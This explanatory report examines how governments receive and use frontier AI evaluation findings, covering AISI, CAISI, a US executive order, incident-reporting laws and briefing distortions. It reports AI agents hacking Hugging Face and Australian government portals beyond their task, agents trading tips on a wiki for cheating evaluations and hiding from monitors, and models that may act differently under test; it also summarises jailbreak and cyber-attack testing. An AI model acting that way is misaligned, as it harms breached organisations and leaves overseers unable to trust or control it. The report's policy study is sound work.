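# How governments use or ignore the findings of frontier AI evaluations

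## What evaluators tell governments, and what counts as using it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Evaluators run structured tests, called evaluations, on such a model before and after its release. They give it difficult tasks, try to get past its restrictions, or watch what it does when it works alone. A finding is what an evaluator concludes from an evaluation, including how uncertain the conclusion is. Findings are distinct from advice. An official can accept the finding that a model can break into a company network unaided, but reject the advice to take the oldest systems offline.

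Governments were late to this work. In 2023 the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, met Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026. In November 2023 he announced the body now known as the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar organisations.

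### Three kinds of finding

A capability result is a conclusion about what a model can do. A recent example comes from AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without planting a way in for attackers, and had three OpenAI models attack it. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

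The conditions of the test affect what its result shows. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the researchers had intended, though no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, but is little evidence of whether they could have gained one from outside. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) nonetheless quotes AISI describing the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind that the institute had not seen before. The models may be capable of more than they did in the test, even though it was easier than a real attack in some respects.

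A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way round it. Safeguard results record whether testers found a jailbreak and how much work it took. AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express. The team passes such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness, so the results can go out of date within weeks. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. An official who wants to know what the public could do with a released model needs results on both what the model can do and how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards.

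Reports of unwanted behaviour describe things a model did that nobody asked it to do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model, which had then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, raised the disclosure at a House hearing the next day. Such reports don't include a score, and officials often depend on the developer for the account of what happened. Evaluators also look for such behaviour in advance. AISI, for example, studies whether models recognise a test and act differently during it. If they do, the other two kinds of finding become less reliable too.

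### Who produces findings and who receives them

AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff. It says its tasks are to test leading systems before and after launch, inform policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and research remedies. It has no regulatory power. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. Its researchers do not learn how developers train the models it tests.

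The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The government renamed it in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now sets out its mandate under the new name. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and works on evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. AISI's description of its own role includes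 no comparable duty to promote an industry.

AISI and CAISI do not license models and cannot ban them. A developer that receives a worrying result from either body may delay the release, change the model or release it unchanged. Only another part of government can compel the developer to act, which is why it matters how findings lead to government decisions.

AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The congressional statement behind that sum, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, says "up to" $10 million, within at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's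 annual budget. The £360 million figure that also circulates for AISI is total government backing, not annual funding. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives CAISI an operational budget of $15 million, which does not match the appropriation. Even on that figure, AISI has nearly six times as much. Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, and believes it needs closer to $100 million.

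AISI warned in July 2026 that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on the test's computing budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded evaluator may therefore report a lower capability than a well-funded one would find in the same model.

Developers also test their own models, with access that no outsider has and an interest in the outcome. Other testers are independent of both the developers and the state. They include METR, an American non-profit that measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete on their own, and British firms such as Apollo Research.

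The recipients are more scattered. In Britain they include the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who received a letter from AISI on the growing risks of AI in November 2026 and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. They also include security officials, such as those at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. In the United States, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the chairman of a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Legislators hear about findings in committee. Diplomats need them for negotiations.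 Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, and AISI is to supply details of proposed standards before the group's next meeting.

### What counts as use

In a classic 1979 article, Carol Weiss, an American scholar who worked extensively with the US government, distinguished seven meanings of an official "using" research. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises them. Later scholars condensed the seven into three. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, a study protocol, credits the underlying typology to Weiss and its expansion to Pelz.

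In instrumental use, a finding directly changes a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials see a problem, perhaps long before any decision. In symbolic use, officials cite a finding to support a position they already hold. Weiss's seven meanings also included tactical use, in which an agency points to research to deflect criticism. Most later writers count this as symbolic.

Weiss expected little instrumental use, and thought it "wildly optimistic" to suppose that officials would commission a study and then act on it. She argued that this requires a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and somebody with the authority to make it. The research must also be clear, arrive while the decision is open, make sense to those who read it, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss was writing about social science, which officials are seldom waiting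 for. AISI and CAISI sit inside government and test models with particular officials in mind, so instrumental use should be more common for their findings, but most of her conditions still apply. Conceptual use is probably more frequent in any field. Conaway, writing about education, cites an earlier article by Weiss for the point that officials mostly turn to research to orient themselves to a problem.

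Real cases can be hard to classify. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This looks like instrumental use. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior technology official at the centre, said none of the advice was new, only the urgency. By that account, the finding changed how urgent the problem seemed more than what the centre recommended.

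Obernolte's use of the Hugging Face attack was symbolic, and it shows that the term need not be an insult. He told the hearing that the attack underscored the urgency of CAISI's mission. He already held this view. His committee had approved his bill the month before, and he had already proposed $100 million a year for the centre and withdrawn the proposal. The attack may have strengthened his view, and it gave him a better argument to put to colleagues.

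In 1980 Knott and Wildavsky published another scheme, a ladder of seven stages of use. At the bottom, an official receives the research. Higher up, the official understands it and then begins to think differently because of it. At the top, the research shapes what the government does and what follows. *Knowledge in process*, a study of local health policy, compares the two schemes and places instrumental use near the top of the ladder and conceptual use lower down. Symbolic use has no obvious place on it. The ladder is still helpful for showing how far a finding got, since a finding can stop at any stage.

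### Five ways a finding can fail to count

Some findings never reach the officials who could use them. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, so other regulators and legislators may not know that a result exists. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Officials also remain uninformed when a developer refuses access to a model, because the evaluation then produces no finding.

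Some findings reach governments late. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite this report, say AISI regained access after 17 days. If a company releases a model during such a gap, AISI's findings will describe a model already in use instead of warning governments before its release. AISI can work quickly once it has access, and it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. A harder problem is that companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. AISI warned in its November letter that governments could learn of new capabilities late for this reason, according to a summary by Inc. Russia.

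An official may also receive a finding in time but misunderstand it. The Jakarta Post wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to solve Zero Energy. That was its fastest run, and Engadget gives the median as about 15 hours. A minister who hears only the accurate figure of "five hours" will underestimate how long the model typically takes. One who does not hear that AISI disabled the safeguards may think any ChatGPT subscriber can do the same. An official can also make the opposite error and take a modest score from a low-budget test as proof that a model is harmless.

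Sometimes an official understands a finding, but other considerations outweigh it. For example, the head of a ministry that pays benefits through an old computer system could accept the Zero Energy result in full, read the NCSC's advice, and still keep the system running because people need the payments. Disbelief is harder to classify. The Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". A leader who says this may have examined the evidence and thought it weak, or may not have looked at it.

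Finally, someone who holds a finding may suppress it by blocking it or changing its meaning. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted as a result, while others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics' fear is not evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

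The phrase "ignoring the experts", which people tend to use for all five, fits only where somebody could have taken a finding into account and chose not to. Suppression meets that test, although the person who ignores the finding may be an intermediary and the minister may know nothing about it. An official who dismisses a finding unread has ignored it, but one who weighs it and decides against it for stated reasons has not, even if the decision turns out badly. Missing, late and misunderstood findings are failures of delivery or comprehension, and become neglect only when the official caused them, for instance by arranging not to be told.

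All five look much the same from outside, because in each case evaluators knew something and policy did not change. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know when the finding reached the official, what the briefing left out, and what else the official was considering. Governments rarely publish any of this. Interviews are of limited help. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for measuring the influence of research on policy, notes that officials who use research symbolically may not admit it or even be aware of it, which leaves the observer to judge their motives. Timing can also mislead. A policy that follows a finding may have been under way already, as the NCSC's advice partly was, and a finding that seems to have had no effect may be changing how officials think about a decision they will not face for another year.

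## The routes by which findings reach officials

When a finding reaches an official, and how complete it is, depends largely on who sends it. A state testing body can pass its results to colleagues in government. A developer can submit a model for official review before release, file legally required reports, or write to a government voluntarily. An evaluator can also publish its findings, which makes them available to officials and the public at the same time.

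### From testing bodies to the rest of government

CAISI tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The announcement does not include the results or list the models.

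The process starts with pre-release access, when a developer lets an evaluator test a model before release. Developers frequently give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure everything the model can do, including tasks that the public version's safeguards would block. Staff from other parts of government may join the testing, and the agreements allow some of it in classified environments. Specialists from several agencies also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. A defence or energy department can therefore learn of a result from its own staff, who may have helped produce it, well before anyone writes a report.

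This route works best for specialists. The announcement sets no deadline for passing results upwards and names no senior official who must receive them, so a result that everyone on the taskforce knows may take weeks to reach a cabinet secretary, or may never reach one. The developer also receives the findings. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, so the company learns what CAISI found and can fix it, perhaps before any official outside the testing has heard of the problem.

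Officials without direct access to CAISI's findings could previously read some of its assessments in public. In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing them while the government implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said CAISI continued to evaluate models and coordinate with agencies. If they are right, the instruction had little effect on the national security agencies and mainly affected members of Congress, state regulators and allied governments, who had relied on the public reports.

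Findings have a shorter route to officials in Britain. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, whose ministers are responsible for AI policy. When the department published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* in December 2025, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so one person could take a result from AISI to the prime minister in an afternoon. This route is fast, but it depends on who holds the two posts and may leave no record of what the adviser told the prime minister. A letter, such as the one AISI sent Andy Burnham in November 2026, takes longer but leaves a record.

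Both bodies depend on the developers for models to test. They choose the tests and reach their own conclusions, so developers influence the process mostly through what they supply and when.

### Voluntary review under the American executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off the signing of an earlier version in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about three pages long and mostly concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3 covers the review of new models.

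That section gave the secretaries of the Treasury, war, and homeland security 60 days to set up the review. The secretary of war was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The secretary of homeland security was to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The three secretaries had to consult the national cyber director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the secretary of commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of NIST.

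These officials had two tasks. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the national cyber director, the science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others. The second was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early to strengthen their defences.

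Under the order's framework, developers may give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release, but 30 days is the maximum, and a company that offered three days would still be within the framework. The public may also get the model much later than the partners do. If the partners have it to themselves for a month, the government could have first seen it two months before the public launch.

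The order contains little about who receives the results. The agencies that run the review will know them, and the officials whom the NSA director consults will presumably hear about any model near the threshold. The only other recipients named for the assessments are AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". The order does not require anyone to report to the president, Congress or departments outside the group. The access is also subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms, which may limit how widely results can be shared even within the government.

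Section 2 of the order creates ways for a result to have effects further away. It instructs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry that looks for software vulnerabilities, checks them and coordinates the distribution of patches. It also instructs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital might therefore receive a patch for a flaw that a model had found, without learning anything about the model. That may be enough for the hospital, but a state official deciding whether to replace an old benefits system would need to know more.

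The review is also limited to cyber capabilities. The benchmarking process does not cover findings that a model can help someone make a pathogen, or that it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the American system, officials would have to get such findings through CAISI's agreements or from the developer. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, so a developer may release a model even after the NSA director has designated it.

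The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August the White House said that the framework was final but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". His remark shows that at least one important model went through the review, but not what the reviewers found or who heard about it.

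A Semafor columnist defends the arrangement by arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on what is coming. This describes the NSA's benefit well, since early knowledge of a new way to attack networks is valuable to it whether or not the model is ever released. But only officials who are allowed to know the findings get that head start. Semafor also notes a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the review would apply only to the top American models and would exempt cheaper software. Officials would then have to learn about a capable foreign or low-cost model some other way.

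The American review can also delay findings elsewhere. In September, it reportedly made AISI wait for access to new models.

### Reports that the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each created a legal duty to report, which removes the developer's choice about whether to tell the government, at least on paper.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. These deadlines come from the code of practice that accompanies the Act, while Article 55 of the Act itself requires reporting "without undue delay". Developers who have signed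 the code also send the office a report on each such model around the time of its release, containing their risk assessment and the evaluations behind it. These model reports are the closest that any of the three systems comes to a regular supply of test results, since incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are directly relevant to the warning about internal models in AISI's November letter. However, the summaries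 go to a state emergency office, and the filings are exempt from California's public records law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

The reports officials receive under these laws depend on how the laws define an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it sets a separate, demanding test for models that deceive their developers. Many of the incidents that worried officials in 2026 injured nobody. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover them.

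For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a private message board. They exchanged tips on cheating in their evaluations and on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

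On 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, publicly asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

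Without the filing date, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can tell whether OpenAI filed before or after Reuters published. If it filed before, a legal duty got the Commission the information that elected officials in Washington had asked for and failed to get. If it filed afterwards, the duty produced only paperwork, because the Commission had already learned about the incident from the press.

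The AI Act also provides for alerts from a panel of independent scientists, and SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Most other reports under these laws begin with the developer, which has to notice the incident, decide that it meets the definition, and write the account. A deadline that runs from discovery gives the developer no reason to look harder for incidents. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour and that it would publish its own framework. Johnston replied that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that legislators should widen the existing laws.

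### Publication

Any official can read published findings, including those who were not told about them directly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government released in December 2025 and intends to repeat regularly, draws on two years of tests in fields that include cyber security, chemistry and biology. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from below 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but adds that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

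A minister can quickly understand a trend like this, but it is probably more useful for changing how officials see the problem than for settling a particular decision. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the government did not present it as a prediction or an assessment of real-world risk. The official announcement says that protection varies between companies but does not name those with weak protection, so an official who wanted to act on this would have to ask AISI for the names.

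Pooled results also go out of date quickly. The report estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. At that rate it grows eightfold in two years, so the earliest tests in the report were of far weaker systems than the latest. AISI can publish much faster when it reports on a single model, as it did with Mythos.

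Security concerns and the need to keep developers' trust limit what AISI can publish. A detailed account of a jailbreak helps criminals until the company has fixed it, and a developer that expects embarrassment may be slower to hand over its next model. Partly for these reasons, testing bodies keep much of their work private, so officials who rely on published findings see only the evidence that is safe to publish.

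### When the developer tells the government itself

Sometimes only the developer is in a position to report a finding, as when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament show how the news travelled, almost hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, for internal use only, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance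 scheme. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public interface without an account or password, and it opened internal files.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July had led it to search billions of its earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses to take reports of security flaws from the public. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing and evidence.

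Services Australia staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox review on a Friday afternoon. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September. Services Australia told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, heard about the breach that weekend and announced it the following Thursday, after speaking to Altman.

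| Step | Dates in 2026 (Canberra time) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1½ days |
| First reading to confirmation | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Confirmation to the prime minister's office | 15 to about 19 September | 4 days |
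| Prime minister's office to the public | About 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

The news took about 92 days to get from the server to the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know either. This was the largest delay, and it came from a lack of monitoring, so no notification rule would have shortened it. OpenAI then held the information for at least 29 days. Services Australia could still confirm the vulnerability in September, so it had presumably been open for almost three months. OpenAI knew about it for about a month before the agency that could close it did.

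ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a fuller account to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to the affected organisations, and that it had since learned to inform them "even with partial information". He also said that it should have used the right channels, so that several parts of the government heard at once. He conceded that the response "was not good enough", and agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

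OpenAI had some reason to check its findings before reporting them, since it was working through an enormous quantity of records and a false alarm to a health agency wastes the time of people who have other emergencies. But that excuse is weakened by the fact that, after four weeks of validation, its emailed notice was still wrong or incomplete about credentials, the passwords and keys that let a user into a system. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), took a different position. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the apology, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Both accounts agree that no patient records were involved, but whether an intruder has credentials is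 one of the first things a security team needs to know.

Ministers also repeated an early account that OpenAI's later report called into question. When the government announced the breach, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' dealings with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI reported that its agents had used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system, and that a New South Wales crime statistics site had returned configuration data and logs to them. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible. Marles may have been relaying the information his officials had at the time, which came largely from OpenAI.

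Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. Both complaints are fair, but his own government was responsible for nine days of the delay. When a flaw is reported to a public inbox, technical staff check it, fix it and tell their managers. It seems that nothing in this procedure prompted anyone to ask whether an AI company's loss of control over an agent was a matter for the AI Safety Institute. The institute was the body in Canberra most likely to understand the email's significance, but it found out at the same time as the prime minister's office.

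OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties immediately, sends them regular updates, and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report. If Australia had required notice within 15 days of discovery, it would have been due on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it came. But a law written around serious harm might not have covered the breach, whose impact Marles called "relatively minor".

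A developer can ask outsiders to check its account before officials rely on it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, giving the researchers a few days at its offices to examine roughly the week of the breach and excluding a separate compromise of its own systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that groups such as METR have access "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and want to keep it. Their review still gave officials more than the company's word. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could confirm the security hole in its own server, and the government started a forensic investigation, but the record of the agent's instructions and what else it had tried was on OpenAI's machines.

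The routes compare as follows.

| Route | Speed | Independence from the developer | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body to government | Can take days once evaluators have the model; no set deadline | High for the tests and conclusions, low for access | Low: the agencies involved and the developer |
| Voluntary review under the US order | Before release; access of up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Government runs the test, but the developer decides whether to submit | Very low: nobody has to publish results or confirm taking part |
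| Reports required by law | From 24 hours to 15 days for incidents, depending on the law and the severity | Low: the developer usually detects, classifies and describes the incident | Low: the recipient may confirm that a report exists |
| Publication | Days for a single model; up to two years for pooled results | High, although the developer supplied the model | High, except for details withheld for security or confidentiality |
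| Developer's own notice | No limit unless a law sets one; at least 29 days from discovery in the Medicare case | None, unless outsiders check the account | The developer chooses whom to tell, and the recipient may publish |

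## How a test result becomes a briefing

Senior officials rarely read an evaluator's full account of a finding. A press officer or adviser first shortens it, often more than once, into a briefing, which is a short written or spoken account prepared for a decision-maker. The briefing usually includes the main result but often omits the conditions and qualifications.

### What each shortening drops

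Caveats can start to disappear within the evaluator's own report. The body of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls its eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks an "estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time may have been shorter and progress faster. The executive summary leaves out the words "upper bound", as does Computer Weekly's article *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A minister who read only the summary or the article would have mistaken the slowest likely pace for the best estimate.

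In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed that the institute's internal estimate of the doubling time for task length had fallen to 4.7 months by February, measured from late 2024. At that rate, task length grows about 34-fold in two years, compared with eightfold if it doubles every eight months.

The 40-fold improvement in safeguards announced by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology lost its caveats in the same way. The figure came from AISI's comparison of two models released six months apart, and applied only to certain categories of malicious request. An official who remembered only the number could believe that safeguards across the industry had become 40 times stronger.

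AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows what happens as more detail is cut from a result. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps include stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering software, and the goal is to extract sensitive data from a protected database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

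Governments seldom publish their briefings, so the shortened versions in this table are illustrations.

| Version | Text | What the writer has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI told it to attack and gave it access to the network, which nobody was defending. It would probably do better with more computing power. Nobody knows how it would do against a well-defended network. | The average of 22 steps, the scores of other models, the size of the computing budget |
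| Two sentences | Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done this before. | The instruction to attack, the access, the lack of defenders, the likely effect of more computing power |
| One sentence | Mythos Preview can take over a company network without human help. | The number of attempts, the simulation |
| Headline | AI can now hack companies | The model |

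Even the paragraph omits whether the developer's safeguards were on, because AISI's post does not include this information. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a later AISI document about its cyber tests, which states that the institute "deliberately disables" developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block requests for hacking help. If AISI also did this in April, the result is evidence of the model's capabilities, but not of what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

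The briefing should also make clear whether a score is a floor, meaning the true capability is at least that high, or a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. AISI's result was a floor in one respect, because Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) set for each run. AISI therefore concluded that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The test therefore provides no floor for well-defended networks, and AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack them.

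When AISI measures progress over time on a set of shorter cyber tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. According to AISI, with that budget and in its own set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the set. A briefing that reduces this to "can do 16-minute hacking tasks" presents a figure designed to measure a trend as the limit of what the model can do.

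The person writing the briefing also chooses which number to use. In the same April post, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that test one skill in isolation. One official could accurately be told "73 per cent" and another "3 in 10". The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the equipment, so the result would not support the natural summary that it "cannot attack industrial systems".

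Lack of space explains only some of these losses, since the number of attempts can be given in about six words. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* kept the "3 out of its 10 attempts" and also discussed the limits of the test environment. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* mentions the completed attack in the line beneath its headline but leaves out the seven failures, and the word "unprecedented" does not appear in AISI's post.

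### From three successes in ten to six

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts with each version are too few to establish that the success rate had doubled in a month, but an adviser could easily have written that it had.

A model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time in the long run will sometimes succeed three times in ten and sometimes six. The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which long-run success rates are compatible with a small number of attempts:

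(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

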